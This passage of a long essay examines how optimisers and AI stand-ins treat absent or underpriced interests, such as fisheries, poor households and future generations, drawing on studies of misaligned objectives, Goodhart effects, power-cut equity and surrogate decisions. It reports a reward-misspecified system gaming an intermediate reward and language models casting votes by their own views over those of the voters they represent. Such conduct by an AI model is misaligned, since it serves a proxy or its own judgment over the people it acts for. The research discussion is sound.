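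An operator can test whether the dispute over pure time preference matters for a particular decision. Arrow found the argument about heavy saving convincing, but he thought the case for limiting carbon dioxide held whatever the rate of pure time preference. Chichilnisky and colleagues agree about climate policy, though they warn that a high enough rate can make any future damage look small. The test should therefore use rates that people seriously defend, and vary the end date as well. If a dam's best releases are the same at 0 and 1.5 per cent, the operator doesn't need to settle the dispute. If they differ, somebody has to choose the rate on ethical grounds and justify it to the people who will get less water.

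## What strong optimisation does to interests left out or underpriced

Even a fair discount rate does not help those whose welfare the objective leaves out, which on the Nile includes the fish and the Sudanese farmers who plant on flood-soaked land. If they share a scarce resource with parties the objective counts, a strong optimiser tends to take everything it can from them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show why.

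### Four parties and one limit

In the model, people value several things, such as crops, power and fish. More of each is better, but each uses some of a shared resource and has a minimum below which it cannot fall. The designer gives the optimiser an objective that counts only some of these things.

The limit in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a website that ranks content also works for four parties who share a river. Suppose the squares of their shares can add up to at most 100, and no share can fall below zero. Each extra unit added to a share then uses up more of the 100 than the last. Raising a share from 1 to 2 uses up 3, while raising it from 6 to 7 uses up 13.

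The farms and the power company start with 3 each, and the fishery and the wetland with 6 each. The objective counts only the farms and the power company. The table shows one route the optimiser could take.

| Stage | Farms | Power | Fishery | Wetland | Objective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Best total | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
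| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, because the farms and the power company started with less than the others. After the second row, it does more harm than good. In the last step, the farms and the power company together gain about 0.14, while the fishery and the wetland lose 2.

Adding one more party to the objective may not be enough. If the designer includes the fishery but still leaves out the wetland, the three included parties end up with about 5.8 each and the wetland with 0. The total is 17.3, still less than the starting total of 18.

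### Why the omitted party ends up with the minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final outcome, everything the objective omits is at its minimum. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the optimiser has settled on an outcome that leaves the wetland with more than its minimum.
2. Taking a little water from the wetland frees some of the shared resource. The objective stays the same, because it doesn't count the wetland.
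3. Giving the freed water to the farms raises the objective.
4. A better-scoring outcome was therefore available, so the optimiser had not settled after all.

This holds for any algorithm that can reach the top score, provided the omitted party competes with one that the objective counts. On a real river, water that has driven a turbine can flow on to a fishery, so an optimiser that counts only power may still leave the fish plenty of water. The second step of the proof then fails, because taking water from the fishery does not give the turbine any more.

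The first theorem also doesn't imply that the total falls. If all four parties had started with 1, the same incomplete objective would have raised the total from 4 to 14.1. The second theorem covers the cases where the total does fall, and it needs two conditions:

- For any level of welfare, the outcomes that are possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
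- At least one thing the objective omits can fall low enough. How low depends on the level of welfare in question.

When both hold, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes welfare below that level, however good the starting point was. The first condition tends to hold when each extra unit of something is worth less than the last, or takes more resources to provide, which is true of most uses of water. The second depends on how much people could lose. In the example, nobody's welfare can fall below zero, so the total drops by only about 4. The minimum could be much lower for a fishery that feeds whole villages.

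### Two remedies

One remedy is to limit side effects by making the optimiser leave everything outside the objective unchanged. The fishery and the wetland then keep their 6 each, while the farms and the power company rise to about 3.7 each. The total is 19.5, and no gain in the objective is offset by a loss outside it.

However, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to stop a system from affecting a large and unknown set of things. The remedy also preserves damage people have already done. If earlier projects dried out the wetland, the optimiser would keep it dry.

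The other remedy is to update the objective regularly, so that it always counts the parties who would benefit most from a little more of the resource. At the start, these are the farms and the power company, so the incomplete objective was the right one then. But the designer should have changed it, or switched the optimiser off, once all four parties had 5.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. If the system might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. In theory, combining updates with a limit on side effects leads to the best total, 20.

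### Harm that nobody reports

Somebody has to notice the harm before the designer can update the objective. The designer in the example sees the objective climb from 6 to 14.1, which looks like success. If the optimiser had taken the water from living farmers, they would have complained. Fish can't complain, and people who need the valley's groundwater in 2100 can't complain until it is gone.

Absent parties are therefore more likely than others to be missing from the objective, and less able to get it corrected. A stand-in who can demand a review would help only if someone is measuring the wetland. Slow harm also makes the speed condition much harder to meet. If the damage takes thirty years to show, the optimiser would have to change the river very little in that time.

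Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report an objection from Neth, who finds the omission theorems insightful but too narrow. The theorems don't cover the case where a designer uses an objective that counts everything people care about, but in a simpler way than people do.

Cross and colleagues show that close agreement with human values isn't enough either. In one of their examples, an AI system sets two switches at a railway junction. Its scores match people's for three of the four settings, but it gives the top score to the fourth, in which two trains crash, and so chooses that one. The example proves that a disastrous objective can pass a demanding test, but it doesn't prove that training is likely to produce such an objective.

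One proposal is to limit how hard a system optimises. A quantiliser, for example, picks at random from the top-scoring tenth of actions instead of always taking the best. At a dam, this would make the most extreme policies less likely, but it would not save a wetland if nearly all the policies in the top tenth drained it.

### When an interest counts for too little

In the four-party example, undervaluing interests does much less damage than leaving them out. If the designer counts the fishery and the wetland at half their true worth, those two end up with about 3.2 each and the other two with 6.3 each. The total is 19, which is better than at the start.

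That result depends on each extra unit costing more than the last. Suppose instead that the four shares only have to add up to 20. If the designer counts a unit for the wetland or the fishery as 0.99 and a unit for the others as 1, that small difference leaves the total at 20 but gives all the water to the farms and the power company.

Power cuts resemble this second case. When supply falls short, grid operators disconnect some customers to keep the whole system from failing, which engineers call load shedding. An operator who wants to minimise the cost starts with the customers whose electricity has the lowest value, and disconnects all of them before moving on to anyone else.

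### Who loses power

Operators usually price unsupplied electricity at the value of lost load, an estimate of what a missing megawatt-hour costs the customer. *How detailed value of lost load data impact power system reliability decisions* (Ovaere, Heylen and colleagues, 2016) tests what happens when operators use more detailed estimates. In Norwegian surveys, the value per megawatt-hour was 469 euros for homes, 10,926 for industry and 17,984 for shops and offices.

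Ovaere and colleagues simulated a small grid with five connection points, comparing an operator who used one value for everyone with one who could disconnect homes and businesses separately, using a different value for each. The second approach reduced expected costs by 43 per cent with Norwegian data, 30 per cent with American data and 9 per cent with British data, but nearly all the power cuts then fell on homes. At one point on the Norwegian grid, the time homes spent without power rose from about 1 minute a year to 128, while for businesses it fell from 0.4 minutes to almost none.

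The average Norwegian customer's time without power also rose, from 1.9 to 27.9 minutes, because disconnecting homes had become cheaper than preventing shortages. This may be a reasonable choice, since losing power usually matters less in a home than in a factory. Ovaere and colleagues suggest that households might accept more time without power in return for lower bills. The lower bills would actually compensate the losers, which the Kaldor-Hicks test doesn't require. Changing the value only by season and time of day saved 11 per cent in Norway and didn't make the cuts less equal.

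*Equity in Energy Resilience* (Murphy and Kwoka, 2024) explains how the values assigned to power cuts can treat rich and poor homes differently. A common method counts lost time as lost wages. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a typical earner in the bottom tenth makes 15,000 dollars a year, so an eight-hour power cut counts as a loss of 60 dollars. For a typical earner in the top tenth, the same cut counts as a loss of 2,138 dollars.

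If a week's groceries spoil as well, the poorer household loses 153 dollars, or 53 per cent of its weekly budget, and the richer one loses 2,408 dollars, or 23 per cent. A utility that spends money wherever it prevents the largest dollar loss will favour the richer neighbourhood, although the poorer household suffers more.

Asking people what a power cut would cost them can still underprice the harm. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* puts the current value of lost load at £23,271 per megawatt-hour. It also finds that people would accept less compensation for a short cut than in a 2011 study, possibly because of battery-powered devices or pressure on household budgets. If budgets are part of the explanation, hardship has lowered the measured harm. *When Do Consumers Lose from Variable Electricity Pricing?* (2025) adds that willingness to pay misses the damage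 to health when poor households heat or cool their homes too little.

Objectives that use no prices can still favour some customers. Power lines lose more energy over longer distances, so software that minimises these losses tends to disconnect remote customers first (*Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization*, 2024). In *Restoring Power Fairly* (2026), the cheapest repair plan after a disaster can leave areas with low demand waiting longest, even when they have no other source of power. *Managing Wildfire Risk and Promoting Equity through Optimal Configuration of Networked Microgrids* (2023) compares an objective based on demand with one based on customers' vulnerability, which doesn't give heavy users priority.

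### Who pays on the optimal climate path

In *Intergenerational Equitable Climate Change Mitigation*, Fries and Quante (2023) rebuilt the 2016 version of Nordhaus's climate model, DICE, to study how it spreads costs between generations. DICE cuts emissions until one more dollar spent on cuts would prevent only a dollar of discounted damage. This rule does not account for how evenly generations share the total cost.

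Climate damage comes, on average, about 70 years after the emissions cuts that would have prevented it, so the people who suffer the damage are largely not the ones who would have paid for the cuts. On the emissions path that is optimal in the DICE model, later generations lose a larger share of their income to climate damage and emissions cuts combined than earlier ones do. The imbalance grows if interest rates are uncertain and governments adjust climate policy as rates change.

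Losing a larger share of income is not always unfair to later generations, because DICE projects that they will be much richer. A generation with an income of 300 that loses 6 per cent still has 282 left, while one with an income of 100 that loses 2 per cent has 98. But part of the later generation's loss comes from damage that earlier people caused.

### Losses that nobody can undo

Prices can also leave out the value of keeping a choice open, which the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed in 1974. Suppose a river authority can drain a floodplain for farming, which would earn 3 million dollars this decade and 8 million in the next. If it keeps the floodplain, the fish there are equally likely to turn out to be worth 20 million dollars or nothing in the next decade.

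Draining the floodplain now earns 11 million. The fish are equally likely to be worth 20 million or nothing, so they are worth 10 million on average. If the authority waits ten years to find out which, it can keep the floodplain if the fish are worth 20 million and drain it for 8 million if they are worth nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 14 million on average. An analyst who compares only the value of draining now with the average value of the fish would destroy the floodplain too early, even with the right prices and no aversion to risk.

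An optimiser can include this value if its model covers what people might learn and what they can no longer reverse. The Nile controller's five numbers cover neither, so if two policies lead to the same reservoir levels, the controller treats their futures as identical, even if one has wiped out a fish species.

Waiting isn't always the cautious choice, though. It helps only if people will learn something useful in time, and it can also cause permanent losses. If the dam is delayed, for example, an Ethiopian child may spend their whole childhood without electric light.

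### Catastrophes too rare to sample

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that unlikely catastrophes could dominate the case for cutting emissions. Suppose a loss of 10 has a probability of 1 in 10, a loss of 100 has a probability of 1 in 100, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total depends on the largest loss the analyst includes. The expected loss is 3 if the analyst stops at a loss of 1,000, and 6 if the analyst stops at a million.

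People can't lose more money than they have, but in the formulas economists commonly use, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman showed that if extreme warming is likely enough, the expected loss becomes infinite, and cost-benefit analysis would justify giving up almost anything to reduce the risk. Nordhaus objected that this result depends on special assumptions about welfare when consumption is near zero. Weitzman accepted that analysts need some upper limit on the loss, but the limit they choose may determine the result.

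If a policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying a fishery, a thousand simulated futures have only about a 10 per cent chance of including a collapse. A system trained on them would usually learn that the policy is safe. Designers can simulate rare disasters more often and adjust the probabilities afterwards, but only for disasters they have thought of.

### Can better prices and added terms fix this?

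Defenders of optimisation reply that all these faults lie in the objective and can be fixed there. The designer can add the wetland, correct the outage values for income and include a penalty for irreversible loss. On this view, the same strong optimisation that harmed these interests will then protect them.

The reply works quite well for outages. Under the distributional weights Freeman and Groom recommend, a dollar lost by the poorer Bay Area household counts about 87 times as much as a dollar lost by the richer one. The poorer household's 60 dollars of lost wages then count more than twice as much as the richer household's 2,138 dollars.

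An extra term also helped in DICE, where Fries and Quante added a steep penalty for climate damage above 3 per cent of GDP. This in effect capped each generation's costs at that level and shared them much more evenly, although the present generation still paid the least. The penalty works much like a hard limit, and they describe the 3 per cent figure as an illustration, so anyone using this approach would have to justify that figure or choose another.

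New prices will contain errors too, and it matters how large the worst ones are. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies measures that equal the true goal plus an error. If the goal and the error are independent, both follow bell curves, and the goal's variance is four times the error's, about 80 per cent of any very high score comes from the goal, so optimising harder still improves the true outcome.

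The result can reverse if huge errors are more common than under a bell curve, because the highest scores then come mostly from errors. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the true goal falls to its minimum as the score rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that this kind of error can make a measure harmful even when it is closely correlated with the goal. For a dam, designers should therefore check the highest-scoring policies most carefully, since a mistake in the river model may have put them at the top.

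An added term can also reward the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a system with three states. Waiting earns nothing, preparing earns −1 and success earns, say, 100. If leaving the waiting state takes 100 steps on average, and success leads straight back to waiting, the best policy earns about 0.97 a step.

Suppose the designer gives preparing a reward of 5 because it leads to success. The system can then earn 5 a step by preparing forever, compared with about 1 a step for going on to succeed. It therefore never succeeds, and its true result is a loss of 1 a step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove this only for their simple example, but a dam could have a similar problem. A designer who rewards full reservoirs to protect people in future droughts might get a controller that holds water back when a drought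 comes.

In *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids*, Pollack, Piansky and colleagues (2024) tested fairness rules on a realistic but artificial model of the Texas grid. Operators in the model could switch off power lines to prevent wildfires, or spend a billion dollars burying some of them. Without that spending, Indigenous residents lost about twice as large a share of their electricity as the average Texan. Low-income residents lost less than average, so a correction based on income would have missed the worst-hit group.

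The researchers then required at least 40 per cent of the money, or of the reduction in power cuts, to go to vulnerable areas. They based this on a target the Biden administration had set for federal spending, and used two official indices to identify the areas.

| How the planner spends the billion dollars | Electricity lost by Indigenous residents | Electricity lost by everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise total cuts | 0.97% | 0.33% |
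| 40% of money to vulnerable areas, climate and economic index | 1.07% | 0.35% |
| 40% of reduction to vulnerable areas, climate and economic index | 1.41% | 0.45% |
| 40% of money to vulnerable areas, social vulnerability index | 1.18% | 0.37% |
| 40% of reduction to vulnerable areas, social vulnerability index | 0.88% | 0.37% |
| Minimise the share lost by the worst-hit group | 0.75% | 0.49% |

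Three of the four rules for vulnerable areas left Indigenous residents worse off than no rule would have. Pollack and colleagues think the main reason is that the indices describe whole neighbourhoods. Indigenous residents were less than 5 per cent of the population even where they were most numerous, so the indices mostly reflected their neighbours' circumstances. The rules may also have directed money to areas where burying lines was expensive or few people lived.

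Minimising the worst-hit group's share protected Indigenous residents, but total cuts rose by about half. Adding one of the 40 per cent rules kept most of the protection (0.79 per cent) and reduced the overall loss to 0.41 per cent. Both approaches worked because the researchers had listed Indigenous residents as a separate group and had census data on where they lived, and no such data exist for people who will live in Texas in 2100.

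## Can anyone tell what the absent would want?

Some of what people in 2100 will want is easy to guess, even though we can't consult them. Whatever their tastes in music or politics, they will need to drink, eat and stay healthy. An operator who empties the reservoirs before they are born can't use uncertainty about their wants as an excuse.

The prediction becomes less useful once it has to include a quantity. Suita, a Japanese city of about 380,000 people near Osaka, built its infrastructure quickly in the 1960s. An engineer at the time could be sure that people in 2022 would want clean water, but could hardly have known how much. *Thinking from the perspective of imaginary future generations changes the public perception* (Fuchigami, Ikenaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that the city now supplies less water than it used to, because large users have cut back, people conserve water and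 household equipment uses less of it.

Knowing people's basic needs also doesn't settle most disputes in a river basin. The need for drinking water justifies keeping a minimum volume behind the dam, but the operator can't infer from it whether people in 2100 would rather inherit a wet floodplain or the schools that another decade of irrigation could pay for.

For anything above the minimum, the operator has to rely on a guess, usually from a stand-in for the absent party. It helps to ask separately whether the stand-in changes what people decide, whether it is right about the absent party, and whether anyone could check. A moving speech on behalf of the people of 2100 could change every vote and still be wrong about what they would want.

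### How well relatives guess

Hospitals face a similar problem when a patient is in a coma. Most American states tell doctors to ask a relative or another stand-in, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. To test how well this works, researchers ask people what treatment they would want in an imagined illness, and separately ask their stand-ins to predict their answers.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a systematic review of 16 studies that tested how well stand-ins predict which treatment a patient would want. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and stand-ins, the stand-ins were right about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. Stand-ins chosen by the patients did no better than the next of kin, and several studies found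 that doctors did worse than either.

Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed research on dementia and found that stand-ins predicted patients' wishes with a median accuracy of 71 per cent and a range of 33 to 100 per cent. The evidence is mixed on whether discussing those wishes beforehand helps. Some studies in that review found that stand-ins who had done so were more accurate, while the earlier review found no benefit. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older people's knowledge of their partners' wishes, cites research in which discussion only made stand-ins less likely to answer that they didn't know, which would make them sound more certain without being more accurate.

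Raw accuracy can also overstate what stand-ins know. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of 200 pairs, relatives correctly predicted 96 per cent of patients' decisions about a stroke drug. But 97.5 per cent of the patients wanted the drug, and the relatives guessed "yes" equally often. Two strangers who each said yes that often would agree 95.1 per cent of the time by chance. A statistic called kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the relatives closed:

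kappa = (0.960 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

A perfect score is 1. For a decision about joining a clinical trial, kappa was −0.02, slightly worse than chance.

Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a rule that used no information about the individual patient's wishes. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, because surveys showed that most Americans felt that way. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and the stand-ins in 78.4 per cent of the same cases, which were probably easier than most.

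This is encouraging for living people whom an operator can't reach. A survey of farmers in similar places might be about as good as a spokesperson at predicting what the farmers around Lake Victoria want. But the rule worked because researchers had already surveyed many Americans, and nobody can survey people who will be born in 2120.

Personal data won't solve that problem either. Some researchers have proposed training a language model on a patient's digital records to predict what the patient would choose. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies that if the records show the patient's wishes, people can read the records directly, and if they don't, the model produces plausible answers that at best reflect what similar people want. People not yet born have left no records, so a model can give only plausible answers about what they would want.

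### Residents who answer from 2050

Researchers in Japan have tried to change how living people think about the future, using a method called Future Design. Participants imagine that they have travelled, without ageing, to a future year, and from there they advise people in the present. The researchers call these participants "imaginary future generations".

The first trial with local residents took place in Yahaba, a town in northern Japan. One group spoke for the present and another for the future, and they negotiated a plan for reviving the area. Fuchigami and colleagues report that taking the future role led to new proposals and a stronger motivation for change. Supporters also credit the method with helping residents accept higher water rates. They may be right, but we can't tell from one town whether rates would have risen anyway.

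*Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply* (Hara, Ikenaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the method with 15 employees of Suita's water bureau, in five sessions during August and September 2022. In the first session, the employees described the city's water supply in 2050 and proposed measures for the next long-term plan. In the second, they assessed a decision from 30 years earlier and wrote advice to the people who had made it. They then answered the original questions again as residents of 2050.

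The answers changed a great deal, and Hara and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change in the criteria the officials used. In the future role, the officials paid more attention to how households use water and wrote with a stronger sense of crisis. But no comparison group discussed the plan for as long without taking on the future role, so longer discussion may explain part of the change.

Hara and colleagues also cite earlier workshops in which people playing future residents took an interest in needs that every generation shares. This fits the idea that basic needs are predictable, but it may only mean that those needs are the easiest to imagine.

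The largest test was a postal survey in Suita in the summer of 2022. Fuchigami and colleagues sent it to 2,000 randomly chosen households and received 696 valid replies. Respondents answered as themselves, read two pages about the method, then answered again as residents of 2050 looking back at 2022.

| Question | As themselves | As residents of 2050 | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the current water rate high? (1 = very low, 5 = very high) | 3.25 | 2.59 | 0.52 |
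| Would you accept paying more? (1 = definitely, 5 = definitely not) | 2.98 | 2.54 | 0.45 |
| Should the city share services with its neighbours? (1 = definitely, 5 = definitely not) | 2.03 | 1.94 | 0.13 |
| How large an increase would you accept? | 29.8% | 32.9% | 0.11 |

The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The future role therefore made people noticeably more willing to pay more in principle, but hardly changed how much more they would pay. The difference in the last row could be due to chance, and only 201 people gave usable answers to that question from both viewpoints.

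People's expectations for the city made a bigger difference to that amount. Those who expected it to decline would accept a 34 per cent increase even when answering as themselves, while those who were optimistic accepted only 24 per cent in the 2050 role.

The survey may also exaggerate the effect of the role. Everyone answered in the same order, with an explanation of the method in between, so people could easily guess that the researchers expected different answers the second time. Assigning each household at random to one viewpoint would largely solve this. Even then, the imagined resident of 2050 enjoys the new pipes without paying the bill for 2022, and people may approve a higher bill more readily when they imagine that somebody else has paid it.

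### Letters from the future

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 1,654 parents in the United States with a child aged 15 or under. All of them read about two versions of 2050, one in which the public had supported climate policy and one in which it had not. They were randomly assigned to read a formal report, a letter from a stranger living in 2050, or a letter in the name of their own child. The language model GPT-4 wrote the letters, using the child's name, age and location for the last group.

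| Compared with the formal report | Letter from a stranger | Letter from own child |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy for people in 2050 | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Support for climate policies (1 to 7) | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Share of parents donating a 50-cent bonus | +3 points | +4 points |
| How likely the good future seemed (1 to 7) | −0.42 | −0.30 |

The letters clearly increased empathy, but they had no detectable effect on support for climate policies or on donations to a tree-planting charity. The 95 per cent confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than about 0.2 points in policy support, but not an increase of 9 or 10 percentage points in donations.

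One possible explanation is that the letters made the good future seem less likely. People who thought it likely tended to support the policies more, so the lower expectations may have cancelled out the benefit of greater empathy. Powdthavee and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and they treat it cautiously.

The final sample included only parents who had read about both futures, with 659 in the report group, 515 in the stranger's group and 480 in the child's group. If parents who disliked emotional letters were more likely to stop reading, the remaining groups may have differed for reasons other than the letters' effect on them.

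The two studies can both be right. Suita residents took on the role of future people themselves and gave opinions, whereas the American parents read a message and, in one of the tests, had to give up money. Powdthavee and colleagues also cite a 63-country study in which writing letters *to* future generations was among the best ways to increase support for climate policy. People may be more affected by working out what to say to future people than by reading what a machine has written on their behalf. Neither study tested whether real people in 2050 will hold the views that the participants or the model attributed to them.

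### An AI in the empty chair

Some therapists ask clients to speak to an empty chair as though an absent person were sitting in it. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, built a version for public meetings. Their tool transcribes a discussion and uses a language model to invent three absent people whom the decision would affect. It then writes each character's objections, what they think the group has overlooked, and a question for the experts. Fulay and Roy had the idea after watching students at an earlier assembly struggle to play such characters convincingly.

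They tested it with 19 students at a three-day assembly on how to make their university greener. The students had volunteered and already cared about the subject, so their discussions lacked some obvious viewpoints. The students talked in small groups for half an hour, then spent half an hour with the tool. The tool's characters included owners of small local businesses and university maintenance staff.

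The students strongly agreed that the tool had prompted discussion of missing perspectives. At least two groups adopted questions about the cost to small businesses that closely resembled the tool's suggestions. Most of its questions did not make the final list, however, and some students found them too general.

After the assembly, the students also reported more empathy than before for people who disagreed with them about sustainability. Fulay and Roy don't attribute the increase to the tool alone, because the students had also spent the day in other discussions and there was no comparison group.

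The experiment provides even less evidence of accuracy. Fulay and Roy didn't ask any local business owners or maintenance staff whether the characters represented them well. One student warned that the tool could become a "poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". This objection is strong when the missing people work nearby and could be invited, and weaker when they haven't been born yet. However, nobody can correct the tool's portrait of people who don't yet exist.

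For a dam operator, the tool's most useful feature may be that its suggestions can help even when they are inaccurate. If an invented fisherman asks why the model leaves out the floodplain, the engineers can check for themselves whether it should be included. Using the same character to decide how much water the floodplain gets would be much harder to justify.

### When the model's own views take over

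Like human representatives, language models can act as delegates or trustees. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared how the models behave in the two roles in *From Delegates to Trustees*. They invented 100 American voters and had four models vote for each of them on a range of policies.

As a delegate, the model simply predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how much a "yes" and a "no" would benefit the voter in each of six five-year periods, on a scale from 0 to 100. Fulay and colleagues then added up the estimates for each option:

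U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the benefit in the first five years, and α is a discount factor. The option with the larger total won the vote. The researchers also tried a simpler version with one short-term and one long-term estimate.

Each model was also asked for its own opinion, without a voter to represent. On issues that divide experts, such as immigration and the minimum wage, the trustee votes moved towards that opinion when long-term interests were given the most weight.

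| Model | Delegate votes matching the model's own opinion | Trustee votes matching it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

The change was largest for Republican voters. The models cast 19 per cent of those voters' ballots in line with the models' own opinions when acting as delegates, and 62 per cent when acting as trustees. For Democratic voters, the figure fell slightly, from 92 to 86 per cent.

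On issues where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, three of the four models came closer to the experts' view when they acted as trustees. Fulay and colleagues see this as a possible benefit of the role. But every model's own opinion already matched the experts' view on these issues, so the result could reflect either good judgement or a model following its own opinion.

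Because the voters were invented, nobody could check whether the delegates predicted them correctly or the trustees served them well. The models are also old, and newer ones may behave differently, though in both pairs here the larger model changed its votes more than the smaller one did.

The result matters especially for future people, whom a model can represent only as a trustee. If a detailed biography of a Republican voter did so little to limit the influence of a model's own views, the phrase "a resident of the valley in 2150" will probably do even less.

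### Several stand-ins from one model

An operator might give the fishery, the wetland and the later residents one stand-in each, all running on the same model. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that these stand-ins would disagree as much as they should. The evidence comes from 1,980 runs, each with five AI agents, on 12 topics that human citizens' assemblies had discussed. In a third of the runs, the agents answered a survey twice without a discussion, as a baseline.

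Flechtner measured whether discussion made a group's reasoning more consistent. For each pair of participants, the index compares how similar their reasons are with how similar their policy preferences are:

index = 1 − 2 × average gap between the two similarities

Suppose two people give very similar reasons (a correlation of 0.8) but rank the policies quite differently (0.2). The gap is 0.6 and the index is −0.2. If their rankings had a correlation of 0.7 instead, the gap would be 0.1 and the index would be 0.8. Two people who disagree about the policies can still score well if they disagree about the reasons to a similar degree.

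| Measure | Human groups | AI groups told how to deliberate well |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of views before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in variety after discussion | −1.2 | +0.3 |
| Gain in the consistency index | 0.099 | 0.029 |

The AI groups were about as respectful as human ones and justified their positions about as well. But they started with roughly a third as much variety, and talking improved their consistency less. The gains were largest on practical questions, such as what to do about a bridge, and disappeared or reversed on some ethical ones.

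A smaller experiment gave the agents characters based on real participants' answers. This raised the variety of views to 27.7, well above the human level, but discussion still didn't make the groups more consistent. The agents' reasons converged while their preferences stayed the same, whereas in human assemblies preferences converged more than reasons did. The experiment covered only 60 discussions, three topics and two models.

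Flechtner also cites a study that compared 54 models with 526 human participants. The models averaged 0.18 on the index and the humans 0.34, although more than half of the models did about as well as people.

Flechtner concludes that models can support human reasoning on contested questions but shouldn't act as independent participants. The evidence supports caution, but the index doesn't measure whether a stand-in understands the party it represents. A group could get a perfect score by reasoning consistently about a fishery it had completely misunderstood.

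The lack of variety seems the more serious problem for a dam operator. If the stand-ins for the fishery, the wetland and the later residents start with nearly the same views, their agreement on a plan is weak evidence that it suits all three interests. Giving the stand-ins different characters produces more disagreement, but someone has to decide what each character believes.

### Labels that outweigh the facts

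The name a designer gives a stand-in can also matter more than the facts about its interests. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four AI agents play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. Each agent chose between two actions, such as running a clean factory or a polluting one. The researchers wrote 53 scenarios, each with a table of what every agent would gain from every combination of choices.

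In 41 scenarios, the combination in which everyone acted green was a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could gain by changing only its own choice. In the other 12, the combination of pollution, no regulation, no campaign and cheap products was an equilibrium, and the green one was not.

In those 12 scenarios, agents given a short description of their role's motives almost never settled on the polluting combination, even when they also had the full table. With the table but no description, Qwen-32B settled on it in 90 per cent of runs and the smaller Qwen-7B in 65 per cent. The other two models never did.

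The 90-point difference is less dramatic than it sounds, because the polluting outcome requires all four agents to choose it, including the activist, who has to give up campaigning. A single agent that stays in character prevents it. The study also tested only small models, each making a single round of choices.

At a dam, though, a stand-in that sticks to its role regardless of the facts could do harm. A model labelled "the fishery" might produce requests for more water every month, even when a flood is already washing away the eggs. An operator can test for this by changing the river data while keeping the label, which should change the requests. Rewording only the label should not affect the results, but in Manoranjan and Gaikwad's experiment, seven versions of the role descriptions led to more than two different outcomes per scenario on average.

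### Checking guesses about people who do not exist

Passing such a test would show that a stand-in responds to evidence, not that it is right. How far anyone can check whether it is right depends on who is absent. An operator who doubts a model's account of what distant farmers want can send someone to ask a few of them. Researchers can ask patients in advance, but as Shalowitz and colleagues point out, nobody can find out what patients want once they can no longer decide. The 68 per cent figure is for predictions of what healthy or less ill people say about an imagined illness.

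A stand-in's claims about animals can be partly checked. If a stand-in for the fish predicts that they need a deeper channel, the operator can release more water for a season and count how many fish use it. This tests a claim about what fish need to feed or breed, but it doesn't show how much the fishery should count against a harvest.

Researchers can check guesses about what people in the near future will want by waiting and asking them. In 2050, they could ask the residents of Suita whether they wish the city had charged more in 2022. The answer will come too late to affect those pipes, but it could still help to judge the method.

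For a faster test, researchers could give a stand-in only the information available in 1990, ask what people in 2020 would want from their river, and compare the predictions with surveys from 2020. A language model would need training data that stopped in 1990, because later data might contain the answers. Accurate predictions would be real evidence of skill at predicting what people will want in thirty years, but much weaker evidence of skill at predicting what they will want in a hundred and thirty.

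Today's decision will also shape what later people want. If an operator drains a wetland in 2030, people who grow up nearby may never miss it, but if the operator keeps it, people there may love it and be horrified at the thought of losing it. Even if a stand-in predicted both reactions correctly, the operator would still have to choose between them.

Later people's satisfaction is a poor test on its own, because it would let the operator justify almost any loss that people could get used to. Judging whether they will have enough, and which choices they will still have, depends much less on predicting their tastes.

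## Can the weights be trained into a system?

After a designer decides how much a fishery or the residents of 2100 should count, the software still has to act on that decision. The designer can write the weights into the reward or have the software learn them from people's judgements and behaviour. Either way, the software is trained under one set of conditions and then runs the river under others. A fishery can't complain if the software starts to neglect it, so somebody has to test beforehand whether it will still be protected under the new conditions.

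### A fair rule inside the reward

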